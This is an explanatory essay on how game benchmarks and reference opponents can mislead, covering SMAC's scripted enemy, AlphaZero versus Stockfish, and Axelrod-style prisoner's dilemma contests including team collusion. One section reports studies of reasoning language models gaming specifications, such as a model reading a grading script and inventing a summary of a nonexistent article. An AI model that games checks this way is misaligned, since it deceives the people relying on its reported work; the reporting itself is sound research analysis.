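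The score in this case measured the built-in AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", and hardly measured the agents' own ability to fight. The SMAC team changed the code at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. Because of this fix, Dharna and colleagues class the exploit as a flaw in the environment, and note that they would have called it a flaw in the reward if the team had penalised the agents for leaving instead. Since the agents' behaviour would have been identical, it seems more useful to sort such cases by what the agent did than by how developers fixed the problem.

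A better opponent would not necessarily have exposed the problem either. Dharna and colleagues also describe a hide-and-seek game in which both sides learned by playing against each other. The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, and they always won no matter how skilled the seekers were. Designers can address a strategic weakness by writing a stronger bot, but this flaw was in the game itself, so the researchers had to enclose the playing area.

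### Reasoning models that game their tasks

The StarCraft agents found their exploits over many games, because training reinforced whatever earned reward. A language model may find one in a single attempt by reasoning about how the test works. In a 2025 study, Palisade Research asked reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem before answering, to beat a chess engine. Some exploited the setup instead of outplaying the engine. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite this work and a 2025 tic-tac-toe study by Malmqvist, but describe both as toy settings.

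A May 2026 study covers eight settings, none of which is a game. In one of them, the model has to complete several tasks with instructions in separate files, one of which is empty. The model has information showing that a program will check only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist, which is much like winning a game by satisfying the scorer without playing as intended.

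Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models to test whether reinforcement learning contributes to specification gaming. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would take a rate of 10% to 27%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in the settings without coding and by 301% in those with coding.

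Some of the increase may reflect greater ability. The earlier models had trouble making any progress in the more complicated settings, and a model that can't get far enough to cheat will rarely cheat. It's also unclear whether the models had learned particular tricks in training or a general style of reasoning that makes such tricks easier to find. Either way, the practical concern for a game benchmark is that a stronger player may also be better at finding faults in the test.

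The amount of reasoning mattered less. All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed more often at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Two Claude models were at or near their highest rates with no reasoning, so the rate does not always rise with more reasoning.

When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip a task they were unable to do, the rate of specification gaming in the setting with the empty file fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. The option helped less on coding problems with an incorrect test. Telling a model that it may resign or accept a loss might similarly help when it faces an opponent it cannot beat, although the study provides no direct evidence about games. Telling models not to use a specific exploit also reduced the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was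 already low. However, designers can only forbid exploits they have thought of, and nobody had thought of the distant move in five-in-a-row.

### Programs that lose on purpose

Collusion differs from the other cases because the agent gains from having allied programs in the field, whatever its rivals do. The best-known example comes from a 2004 contest marking the twentieth anniversary of Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Every program played every other over many rounds. In each round, two programs that cooperated got 3 points each, and two that defected got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. The contest also had noise, which occasionally reversed a program's chosen move.

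Noise hurts programs that retaliate. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, so one accidental defection between two such players can set off a long run of retaliation. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* how their University of Southampton team avoided this. Each program began every match with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. Two ordinary members that recognised each other cooperated for the rest of the match and ignored accidental defections. A member that recognised the team's leader kept cooperating while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member nothing. Members defected against all other programs.

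Noise could also corrupt the password, so the team borrowed error-correcting codes from communications engineering. These codes add extra moves in a pattern that lets the receiver work out the original message despite a few errors. The best code that Rogers and colleagues tested took 15 moves and could correct up to three errors.

In the experiments, the team played against 18 other strategies with a noise level of one move in ten. After the password, the leader played tit-for-tat against players outside the team, so the ordinary tit-for-tat player in the same field is a good comparison. The strongest rival in every case was Gradual, which punishes each new defection more severely than the last. The table gives average points per round.

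| Team members, including the leader | Leader | Ordinary tit-for-tat | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.207 | 2.347 |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.168 | 2.298 |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.133 | 2.256 |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.103 | 2.218 |

The leader gained from one row to the next because more members gave it points and defected against its rivals, lowering their scores, not because it played better against strangers. With five players, the team took the first five places. Even the members that sacrificed points to the leader finished ahead of Gradual, because cooperating reliably with each other was so valuable in a noisy game.

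The 2004 contest set no limit on entries, and Southampton submitted four teams of 28 players. One of the teams' leaders won with 13% more points than the best competitor from outside Southampton. But *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reposted press report, counts only 60 Southampton programs among 223 entries. If the total of 223 is right, Southampton supplied more than a quarter of the field by either count.

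The rules allowed this, and the organisers had invited researchers to enter more than one player. Slany and Kienreich also entered a team in both 2004 and the follow-up contest in 2005. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its agents had won because they could "collude, rather than compete". For the 2005 contest, the organisers capped entries at 20 per institution but still allowed teams. Southampton won the noisy event again, this time by 5%, although many more researchers had entered teams.

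A team's win is weak evidence that its leader plays the prisoner's dilemma well against strangers. Slany and Kienreich separated team success from individual skill by also entering a program designed to compete alone, which came first or second among individual strategies in the leagues it joined. Ranking individual entries separately removes the advantage of points given by teammates, but teams still lower the scores of other entrants.

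Changing the contest's format was less effective. One proposal was to hold repeated tournaments and eliminate the player with the lowest total score so far after each, which was expected to soon remove the team members who sacrificed themselves. In the noisy game those members scored well, so the weakest outsiders were eliminated instead. A team of three or more won every time under this format, compared with 86 to 96% of ordinary tournaments. A harsher version, which ignored earlier results and eliminated the lowest scorer in the latest tournament, cut the team's success to about half. Rogers and colleagues attribute much of that drop to the luck involved in judging players on one tournament.

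### When exploiting a weak bot is the task

Cases are often hardest to classify when the software is working correctly. For example, an agent may always play rock against the bot that favours scissors. This counted as a success in Billings's contest, but it would be a measurement error in a test of general strength.

SMAClite has a less obvious example. In one scenario, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five zealots, which have to get close to do damage. The agents learned to retreat, shoot and retreat again while the zealots chased them around the map. A human player might well give up the chase or try to trap the stalkers. Michalski and colleagues call the agents' approach the intended strategy, and they treat tactics that "outsmart the handwritten enemy AI" as evidence that the benchmark works. That is reasonable for a test of whether several agents can coordinate their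 movements, but it would be much less reasonable to conclude that the agents could beat a person commanding the zealots.

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) explicitly trained prisoner's dilemma strategies to do well against a known collection of more than 170 opponents, including many classic strategies. All the trained strategies won standard tournaments against the rest of the collection. Calling this overfitting would be unfair, since fitting the collection was the task, but finding out how the strategies would do against unfamiliar opponents would take a different test.

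One way to tell an intended exploit from a measurement error is to ask how the designers would respond to it. The SMAC team changed its code when agents handed their units to the built-in AI, which is strong evidence that it regarded the wins as worthless. The organisers of the prisoner's dilemma contest limited team size but let teams continue. If a test's designer would replace the bot as soon as an agent found its weakness, the agent's earlier wins shouldn't count as evidence of general strength.

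Designers can also reduce the problem in advance by varying which strategies take part. In *Engineering design of strategies for winning iterated prisoner's dilemma competitions*, Li, Hingston and Kendall ran several series of competitions with strategies drawn at random from a representative set, and judged each strategy on its results across them. A strategy that relies on exploiting one particular opponent will do worse whenever that opponent is absent. The method helps less when nearly every strategy in the set has the same weakness, as with the human-written survivors that filled a whole row of memory.

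## Whether the reference opponent is as strong as its label

A win over a reference opponent is evidence of strength only if the opponent was strong in that match. Benchmarks usually describe the opponent's strength with a label, such as a difficulty level or the name of a champion program. The label can mislead if the opponent doesn't behave as its name suggests or runs with settings that weaken it. People may then draw the wrong conclusion from scores that are accurate and repeatable.

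### An enemy set to "very difficult"

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark that tests whether independent agents can learn to coordinate. Each agent sees only what is near its own unit. Training may use information about the whole map, but in the test each agent must act on its own observations. The benchmark has 14 battle scenarios, and the main score is the share of battles the agents win.

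Samvelyan and colleagues preferred cooperative tasks partly because these avoid the question of which opponents to test against, but every scenario still has an enemy army. They wrote that StarCraft II's built-in AI controls this army using "carefully handcrafted non-learned heuristics". They set the AI to level 7, "very difficult", and asked other researchers not to change the level or the map files. According to a sentence in their appendix, the level significantly affects how the enemy manages its units, but the wording suggests that a "not" may be missing.

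Michalski and colleagues became suspicious because the enemy units in SMAC seemed to behave very simply. They ran three scenarios with agents that acted at random, and changed the difficulty level while keeping the random seed constant. Changing the level had no effect on the enemy's behaviour, and the agents' rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. The behaviour and rewards stayed the same even when they removed the AI player, which left nobody controlling the enemy units.

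After this, Michalski and colleagues were "reasonably certain" that the built-in AI never gives the units any orders. The units' only order comes from a script in the map file, which tells them to advance on a point, usually where the agents start, and attack anyone they meet on the way. StarCraft II units with such an order choose their own targets, so the battle looks normal even though the enemy units get no further orders.

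Random agents probably lose quickly, so this test alone can't rule out an AI that steps in later in a longer fight. Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide independent support in *SMAC-Hard*. They found the order itself in the map files, and it sends every enemy unit to attack towards the agents' starting point.

### What the discovery undermines

A high SMAC score does not show that agents can beat a very difficult StarCraft II opponent, and it may not even show that they fight well. Deng and colleagues found that enemy units sometimes reach their destination without noticing an agent and get stuck there, so agents can hide at first and then attack them one at a time. Many trained teams won this way in an eight-against-nine scenario from the benchmark's "super hard" group.

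The enemy's simple tactics affect comparisons between algorithms much less. Every algorithm faced an enemy following the same order on the same map, so one that won more often was better at that task. The enemy's larger armies also made up for some of its poor tactics, and beating it still required coordination. Samvelyan and colleagues tried a simple program in which the whole team attacks the nearest enemy until it dies and then moves on to the next. It did relatively poorly, even though it could see enemies that the agents could not. QMIX, the best algorithm of the time, made meaningful progress in only two of the five super-hard scenarios.

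Even after the test, *SLICR* (2026) repeats the original description of the standard benchmark as using the built-in AI for the opposing team. This is partly right if "built-in AI" includes the units' automatic targeting, but the difficulty level appears to have no effect.

### Agents that see only the time

The enemy's single order also makes the battles predictable. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) measured this in *SMACv2* by training agents that could see only their own identity number and the current time step. These agents couldn't react to the battle, so they could only learn a timetable, such as moving left for ten steps and then firing at a particular enemy.

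In at least four scenarios, timetable agents trained with MAPPO, another leading algorithm, did as well as agents with their full observations. In some others they won often, but less often than the agents with observations. Either MAPPO or QMIX could learn a good timetable in all but four scenarios.

A second test led to the same conclusion. During training, QMIX estimates how much reward the team can still expect. Ellis and colleagues tried to predict these estimates with every detail of the battle hidden. Their typical error was 5 to 10% of the average estimate for most of a battle and about 15% at its worst.

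These results undermine SMAC as a test of coordination more than the discovery about its enemy does. The designers wanted agents to coordinate by acting on what each could see, but in several scenarios the agents didn't need that information.

Ellis and colleagues' new version, SMACv2, randomizes unit types and starting positions before each battle. The armies start either as mirror images of each other or with the agents surrounded. The timetable agents could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps. QMIX and MAPPO won often on some maps with equal armies but rarely when 20 agents faced 23 enemies.

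However, Deng and colleagues report that the map files still determine the enemy's behaviour in SMACv2. SMACv2's battles are more varied, so agents must pay attention to them, but lower scores there do not mean the enemy is cleverer.

### New scripts for the enemy

Deng and colleagues' benchmark, SMAC-HARD, replaces the enemy's order with scripts that researchers can edit. A language model wrote the supplied scripts and revised them after simulated battles. The benchmark can hold several scripts for one scenario and choose among them at random.

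A small experiment by Deng and colleagues shows why the random choice matters. They trained agents in a battle of ten marines against eleven. One enemy script attacked the nearest agent, and the other attacked the weakest. QMIX and MAPPO achieved perfect or nearly perfect results against either script alone. When the enemy picked one of the two at random, QMIX won 36.88% of battles and MAPPO won 39.38%.

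A wounded agent should retreat if the enemy's script attacks the nearest agent, so that the enemy turns to a healthier one, but should move forward and draw fire while the others shoot if the script attacks the weakest. Agents that don't know which script they face have to work it out during the battle. However, the results are from the first 2 million steps of training, so they may partly reflect slower learning. With the full benchmark's scripts and 10 million steps, QMIX won 68% of battles in the same scenario and MAPPO won 57%.

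Deng and colleagues also tested agents trained against the original enemy on scripts they had not faced in training. In 12 of 23 scenarios, none of the four algorithms won a game. This is strong evidence that the agents had learned a narrow skill, but the new benchmark also changed the maps and some of the code. Running the original enemy in the new code would show how much of the drop came from the scripts alone.

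The agents did best when they controlled three long-range stalkers against short-range zealots. Deng and colleagues report that win rates rose as the number of zealots increased from three to five. They suggest that agents could win the easiest scenario by attacking recklessly, while the harder ones forced them to learn the sound tactic of retreating between shots. QPLEX, another of the algorithms, fits this account, with win rates of 36%, 51% and 86%. QMIX does not, since it did best against four zealots, and neither does HAPPO, whose win rate fell from 37% to zero.

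Researchers can also report results against both enemies, as *MARPO* (2025) does for a new training algorithm. This helps readers judge whether the algorithm's advantage depends on the original script.

### Algorithms that play each other

*StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SC2BA, an environment in which learning algorithms control both armies. In its paired mode, two teams train against each other, so neither has a fixed opponent. Many algorithms reach win rates of nearly 100% against SMAC's usual enemy, but in paired mode win rates fluctuated throughout training. For most of training, the algorithm DOP led in four of the seven scenarios and QMIX led in two.

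Scores had to be lower in this mode. Each algorithm's score is its average win rate against all eight algorithms, including itself, and every win for one team is a loss for another. The average of the eight scores should therefore be at most about 50%, however well the algorithms play. Paired results can rank the algorithms but, like win rates in self-play, can't show whether the whole group is improving.

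SC2BA's mixed mode restores a fixed standard by picking each battle's opponent at random from eight trained teams that no longer learn and the usual scripted enemy. Scores rose more steadily in this mode, and DOP eventually won about 80% of its battles.

Li and colleagues also had agents trained in the paired and mixed modes play agents trained only against the usual enemy. Agents from both modes won more often than their opponents, and those from paired mode did slightly better than those from mixed mode. They attribute paired mode's lead to its changing opponent. But under their standard settings, paired training lasts 10 million steps and mixed training lasts 2 million, so the extra practice could also explain the lead.

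### Opponents that are too weak or too strong

As win rates approach 100% (a ceiling effect) or zero (a floor effect), the differences between agents become harder to measure. The Elo formula gives an idea of how quickly this happens. If an agent is rated d points above its opponent, its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose one agent is 100 points stronger than another and there are no draws. The last column of the table gives the number of games each agent must play before the gap between their win rates is twice its standard error, the typical size of the error due to luck.

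| Opponent's rating | Weaker agent wins | Stronger agent wins | Games needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 below the weaker agent | 96.9% | 98.3% | About 1,080 |
| Equal to the weaker agent | 50% | 64% | About 100 |
| 600 above the stronger agent | 1.7% | 3.1% | About 1,080 |

SMAC's recommended procedure tests each of five training runs on 32 battles, or 160 in total. That would be enough battles to tell the two agents apart against the evenly matched opponent if the training runs were equally good, but far too few against either of the other two opponents.

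SMAC-HARD produced results at both extremes. Deng and colleagues report that nearly all algorithms win almost every battle in the original tasks after 10 million training steps. The next table gives some of their results against the new scripts after the same amount of training.

| Scenario (agents against enemies) | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 marines | 99% | 100% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots against the same | 41% | 87% |
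| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 34% | 94% |
| 27 marines against 30 marines | 3% | 9% |
| 2 marines against 1 zealot | 0% | 0% |

The two algorithms' results differ clearly in the second and third scenarios but hardly at all in the first and last. The last was easy in the original benchmark because the zealot turned towards whichever marine was shooting at it, so the marines could take turns shooting and keep it running between them. The new zealot keeps chasing one marine, who has to keep running while the other shoots. None of the five algorithms tested won a battle against it, so the scenario can't now be used to tell which of them is best.

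Li and colleagues found another floor effect when they gave one side an extra unit. COMA had been the weakest algorithm in battles between equal armies, but when it controlled six marines against five, every other algorithm, including DOP, lost almost every battle. In the original SMAC, where the enemy follows a single order, algorithms had learned to win some five-against-six battles, so an extra marine evidently helps an enemy that learns much more than it helps one that follows a single order.

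The original enemy is still useful in scenarios that give it a large enough advantage. In *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jo, Lee and Han (2026) tested their own algorithm in six of the hardest original scenarios. It won 73% of battles on average, compared with 44% for QMIX. These scores are well below the ceiling that Deng and colleagues describe, perhaps because of different training settings. The six scenarios include all four in which the timetable agents failed, so they are among the better choices for anyone still using the original benchmark.

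### AlphaZero against Stockfish

A well-known dispute in computer chess concerned Stockfish 8, a version of one of the world's strongest chess programs. In December 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by self-play. It played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none.

Critics argued that the conditions had weakened Stockfish. Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its ability to spend extra time on difficult moves, which its developers had put a lot of work into. It ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for its hash table, where it stores positions it has already analysed. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, said that this was far too little for so many threads, that hardly anyone had tested the program with that many, and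 that the version was a year old. He expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions.

Others objected that Stockfish had no opening book (a store of prepared early moves) and that the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, which Stockfish could not have used.

Silver and colleagues answered most of these objections in a December 2018 paper in *Science*. In a new match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes for its hash table and access to endgame tables, which give perfect play once few pieces remain. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won separate matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

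If a draw counts as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64% in the first match to about 57% in the second, which corresponds to a drop in its lead from about 100 Elo points to about 52. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted, although slower games between strong programs tend to produce more draws anyway. The first match probably exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but its conditions did not account for all of it.

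The difference in hardware is harder to resolve, because there is no obvious way to equate specialised chips with ordinary processors. Silver and colleagues tested how much the result depended on computing time by giving AlphaZero less time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish overall with a tenth of the time. The hardware was still unequal, but a modest advantage in computing power is unlikely to explain the win.

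The critics could make specific objections to the first match within days because its conditions were public and people who knew Stockfish well could assess them. SMAC's difficulty setting was public too, but Michalski and colleagues did not publish their test until four years after the benchmark. Stockfish, which has used a neural network to evaluate positions since 2020, is now much stronger than the version AlphaZero beat, so a claim to have beaten "Stockfish" needs to include the version number, time limit and hardware.

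## How the entrants decided Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments

When every program in a contest plays every other, the entrants are each other's reference opponents, so the result depends on who enters. The best-known example is a pair of prisoner's dilemma tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, won both, and many readers took its success as general advice on how to cooperate. The scores from the first tournament and the programs from the second survive, so we can work out how different entrants would have changed the results.

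### The game and the two contests

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used the payoffs that the 2004 contest later adopted: T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating against a defector. Other numbers work if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition means that two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who always cooperate.

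If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. This reasoning fails when the players can't tell which round will be the last. When future rounds matter enough, no strategy is best against every partner, so Axelrod invited people to submit programs and had the programs play each other.

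The first tournament had 14 entries from game theorists, plus a program that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the contest five times. He ranked programs by their average points per match, not by how many opponents they outscored. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each in a match, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

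Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, won with an average score of 504. Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect before the last few rounds. The eight nice programs took the first eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, and the best of the others averaged 401.

Axelrod sent a detailed analysis of these results to everyone who entered the second tournament. That tournament attracted 62 entries from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists. Each pair of programs played five matches of 63 to 308 rounds, averaging 151. Axelrod had drawn the lengths in advance, but the entrants didn't know them. Rapoport resubmitted Tit for Tat, and it won again, with 434.7 points per match to the runner-up's 433.9.

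### Removing entrants from the first tournament

The nice programs got about 600 points from each other, so their order depended on their scores against the other seven. Axelrod found that two of these seven, which he called kingmakers, largely determined that order. The more important was DOWNING, which estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after it defected, then chose the moves it expected to earn the most points. It started by assuming that its partner would not respond to its choices, so it always defected in the first two rounds. Tit for Tat and the second-placed program, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, responded in a way that led DOWNING to cooperate, and they scored 597 and 601 against it. The other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309 against it.

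Each program had access only to its current match, so removing an entrant leaves the scores of all other matches unchanged. Without DOWNING, third-placed NYDEGGER would have won with an average of 509 points, ahead of Tit for Tat with 498.

The success of the nice programs also depended on which other programs entered. If Tit for Tat had been the only nice program against the same seven that were not nice, DOWNING would have won with an average of 458. GRAASKAMP, the other kingmaker, would have come second with 451, and Tit for Tat would have averaged 422. Axelrod wrote that the nice programs did well largely because there were enough of them to raise each other's averages.

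### Tit for Two Tats

Tit for Two Tats, the sample program that Axelrod sent to prospective entrants, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. It defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. It would have averaged 532 points in that field, compared with Tit for Tat's 504. A version of DOWNING with more optimistic initial assumptions about its partners would have averaged 542. Axelrod concluded that even experts had underrated forgiveness.

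The entrants in the second tournament had read this, and the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith submitted Tit for Two Tats, which came 24th of 63. Two people submitted the revised DOWNING, and both entries finished in the bottom half.

Other entrants had drawn the opposite lesson, that forgiving programs would be easy to exploit. TESTER defects in the first round to test its partner's response. If the partner ever defects, TESTER cooperates once and then plays Tit for Tat. Otherwise it cooperates in the next two rounds and then defects every other round. Because TESTER never defects twice in a row, Tit for Two Tats never retaliates, and it gets 3 points and 0 points in alternate rounds. That comes to about 227 points in an average match, while Tit for Tat got 452 against TESTER.

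TESTER came only 46th, because its early defections lost it many points against programs that retaliated. It still lowered the ranking of programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat in the first tournament.

### A small tournament with three possible winners

A smaller example, using ten-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs, shows how the set of entrants alone can change the winner. Suspicious Tit for Tat plays like Tit for Tat but defects in the first round. Each cell gives the row strategy's score against the column strategy.

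| | Tit for Tat | Tit for Two Tats | Suspicious Tit for Tat | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 30 | 25 | 9 | 30 |
| Tit for Two Tats | 30 | 30 | 27 | 8 | 30 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 25 | 32 | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| Always defect | 14 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 27 | 0 | 30 |

The next table gives total scores when only the first four strategies enter and when three more unconditional players join them. As in Axelrod's contests, every entry also plays a copy of itself.

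| | Four strategies alone | With three extra defectors | With three cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 94 | **121** | 184 |
| Tit for Two Tats | **95** | 119 | 185 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 77 | 107 | 173 |
| Always defect | 52 | 82 | **202** |
| Always cooperate | – | – | 177 |

Tit for Two Tats wins the original tournament because it ignores Suspicious Tit for Tat's opening defection, whereas Tit for Tat retaliates, and it and Suspicious Tit for Tat then take turns defecting. Tit for Two Tats loses one point relative to Tit for Tat for each extra defector, because it waits a round longer before retaliating. A player who always defects scores 50 points against each unconditional cooperator, while the two leaders each score only 30. The original four strategies play the same way in the larger fields.

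### Axelrod's conclusions and how he tested them

Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. He advised people in similar situations not to envy the other player's success, not to defect first, to return both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever.

He knew that the entrants mattered, and he tried to find out how much. For the second tournament, he found five programs that between them predicted almost everybody's result. If S_n is a program's score against the entry that came nth, its predicted average is

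120.0 + 0.202·S₆ + 0.198·S₃₀ + 0.110·S₃₅ + 0.072·S₄₆ + 0.086·S₂₇

This formula accounts for 96% of the variance in the programs' average scores. By this formula, opponents like TESTER, the 46th entry, account for about 16 of the 27 points by which Tit for Two Tats trailed Tit for Tat.

Axelrod then recalculated the tournament six times. In five of the recalculations, he made a different one of the five groups of opponents that these programs represent five times as large. In the sixth, he did the same for the part of the scores that the formula leaves unexplained. Tit for Tat won five of these six hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other, behind a program by Robert Leyland that had finished 49th in the actual tournament.

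This is good evidence that the second victory didn't depend on a few lucky pairings, but the variants were more like the original tournament than they sound. Permanent cooperation was worth 453 points in an average match, and Tit for Tat had scored between 446 and 453 against each of the five representatives. Giving one representative more weight could therefore hurt Tit for Tat only if some rival had scored well above 453 against it, as Leyland's program had. All six variants also drew on the same 62 entries, whose writers had read the same report and knew that Tit for Tat might enter.

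Axelrod's other test was what he called an ecological simulation. It treats the tournament as one generation in a population and makes successful programs more common in the next. If x_i is the share of the population that uses program i, and s_i is that program's average score against the current population, then

new share of program i = x_i · s_i / Σ_j x_j · s_j

A program that gets its points by exploiting weak opponents will therefore score lower as they disappear. This happened to Paul Harrington's entry, the only one in the top 15 that was not nice. Its share of the population grew for about 200 generations, then shrank, and was gone by the thousandth. Tit for Tat had the largest share throughout. However, the simulation never adds new strategies, so it can't show what would happen if people kept writing programs to exploit the survivors.

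### Changing the rules of the contest

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-analysed the first tournament's scores. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.) They split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. Across all 756,756 possible splits, Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and one by Stein and Rapoport won 25%.

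The new format removes most of the kingmakers' influence, but rather trivial differences in score then decide the winner. Programs that reach the final are nearly always nice, so they score almost identically against each other. The scores suggest that the two most successful programs both defected in the last two rounds, which they could do because the entrants knew every match had 200 rounds. In one final that Rapoport and colleagues describe, Stein and Rapoport's program beat Tit for Tat by 1,796 points to 1,795. The result shows that Tit for Tat's first place was fragile, but it hardly shows that the two most successful programs had a better approach to cooperation.

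Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents they outscored. Tit for Tat came last with no wins, because it can never outscore its opponent in a match. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. In the 2004 contest that Southampton's team won, the correlation was −0.45.

Counting wins, as is normal in sport, changes the game being tested because it rewards a player for lowering a partner's score as much as for raising its own. A program that always defects never loses a match by this measure. Rapoport and colleagues make a stronger point when they object that Axelrod never defined "effective" play. A reader who wants to know how to do well with one particular partner gets an answer that depends on matches between other people's programs.

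### Binmore's objections and Axelrod's replies

In a 1998 review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore argued that Tit for Tat had not done especially well even in Axelrod's own simulation. When the economist Bruce Linster repeated the simulation without a fixed final round, several strategies survived together, and Tit for Tat was the most common but made up only a little over a sixth of the population. Linster also tried every mixture of the 63 programs as a starting population, and Tit for Tat became the most common in only about a quarter of cases.

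Binmore contrasts this quarter with Axelrod's five wins out of six, which he describes as coming from six different starting populations. But Axelrod's appendix presents the six variants as reweighted scores from a single tournament, so the two figures measure different things. Linster's test is still more thorough because it covers far more mixtures.

A different set of strategies produced a different winner. Linster started another simulation with all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can play. From many starting mixtures, more than half of the final population played Grim, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. This nice but unforgiving strategy had finished seventh in Axelrod's first tournament, under the name FRIEDMAN, behind six other nice programs.

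Binmore also denied that evolution favours niceness. His example is Tat for Tit, which defects until its partner defects too, then cooperates until its partner defects again, and then goes back to defecting. Two copies defect once and cooperate from then on, but against a partner who always cooperates, it defects in every round. Axelrod had found such "mean" strategies thriving at the end of 11 of 40 simulations that allowed new strategies to evolve. According to Binmore, Axelrod replied that they were living off naive cooperators and would have died out in longer runs. Binmore countered that in much longer simulations by Daniel Probst, mean strategies replaced early successes like Tit for Tat.

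A short calculation shows why both outcomes are possible. In ten-round matches, two copies of Tit for Tat get 30 points each and two copies of Tat for Tit get 28. When the two strategies meet, Tit for Tat gets 18 and Tat for Tit gets 23. If a fraction x of the population plays Tat for Tit, that strategy has the higher average when

23(1 − x) + 28x > 30(1 − x) + 18x

which is true when x is more than 7/17, or about 41%. Above this level Tat for Tit takes over, and below it Tit for Tat does, with no naive cooperators involved in either case. Axelrod and a colleague later added Tat for Tit and three other strategies to the original simulation, and Binmore reports that the population still didn't settle on a mixture containing Tat for Tit. As he points out, that doesn't rule out such an outcome from a different starting mixture.

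### Running the original programs again

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the second tournament's surviving programs working on modern computers. The code for the tournament itself is lost, so they wrote an interface that lets the original programs play inside the Axelrod library, a free collection of prisoner's dilemma strategies with software for running contests. (*An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) introduced the library, which then had 136 strategies.)

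Some programs make random choices, so Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs. A similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won about 31%. Axelrod could therefore easily have announced a different winner with the same entrants. The original runner-up, by Danny Champion, fell to 12th. Its code contained a bug that could carry information from one match into the next, but nobody knows whether this affected the original result.

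On average, programs cooperated in 75% of rounds, probably because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with Tit for Tat. To see how much a few more entries would have mattered, Knight and colleagues added every possible set of one to four strategies from 209 others in the library, almost 79 million tournaments in all. Tit for Tat won 85% of the tournaments with one added strategy, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. These calculations reuse scores from many repeated matches, which should remove much of the luck, so the rise from 63% with no added strategies to 85% with one needn't mean that adding a strategy helps Tit for Tat. The results still support Axelrod's claim that his winner was hard to displace while his original entrants made up most of the field.

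When each move had a 1% chance of being reversed, Borufsen's program came tenth among the original entrants and Tit for Tat finished below it. Knight and colleagues point out that this test is a little unfair, since the entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

### Strategies trained on the library

In the largest pool, which had 272 strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the originals, in 16th place. Harper and colleagues had trained 11 of the 15 strategies above it against the library's collection. In their tournament of 176 strategies, Tit for Tat never won in 50,000 repetitions.

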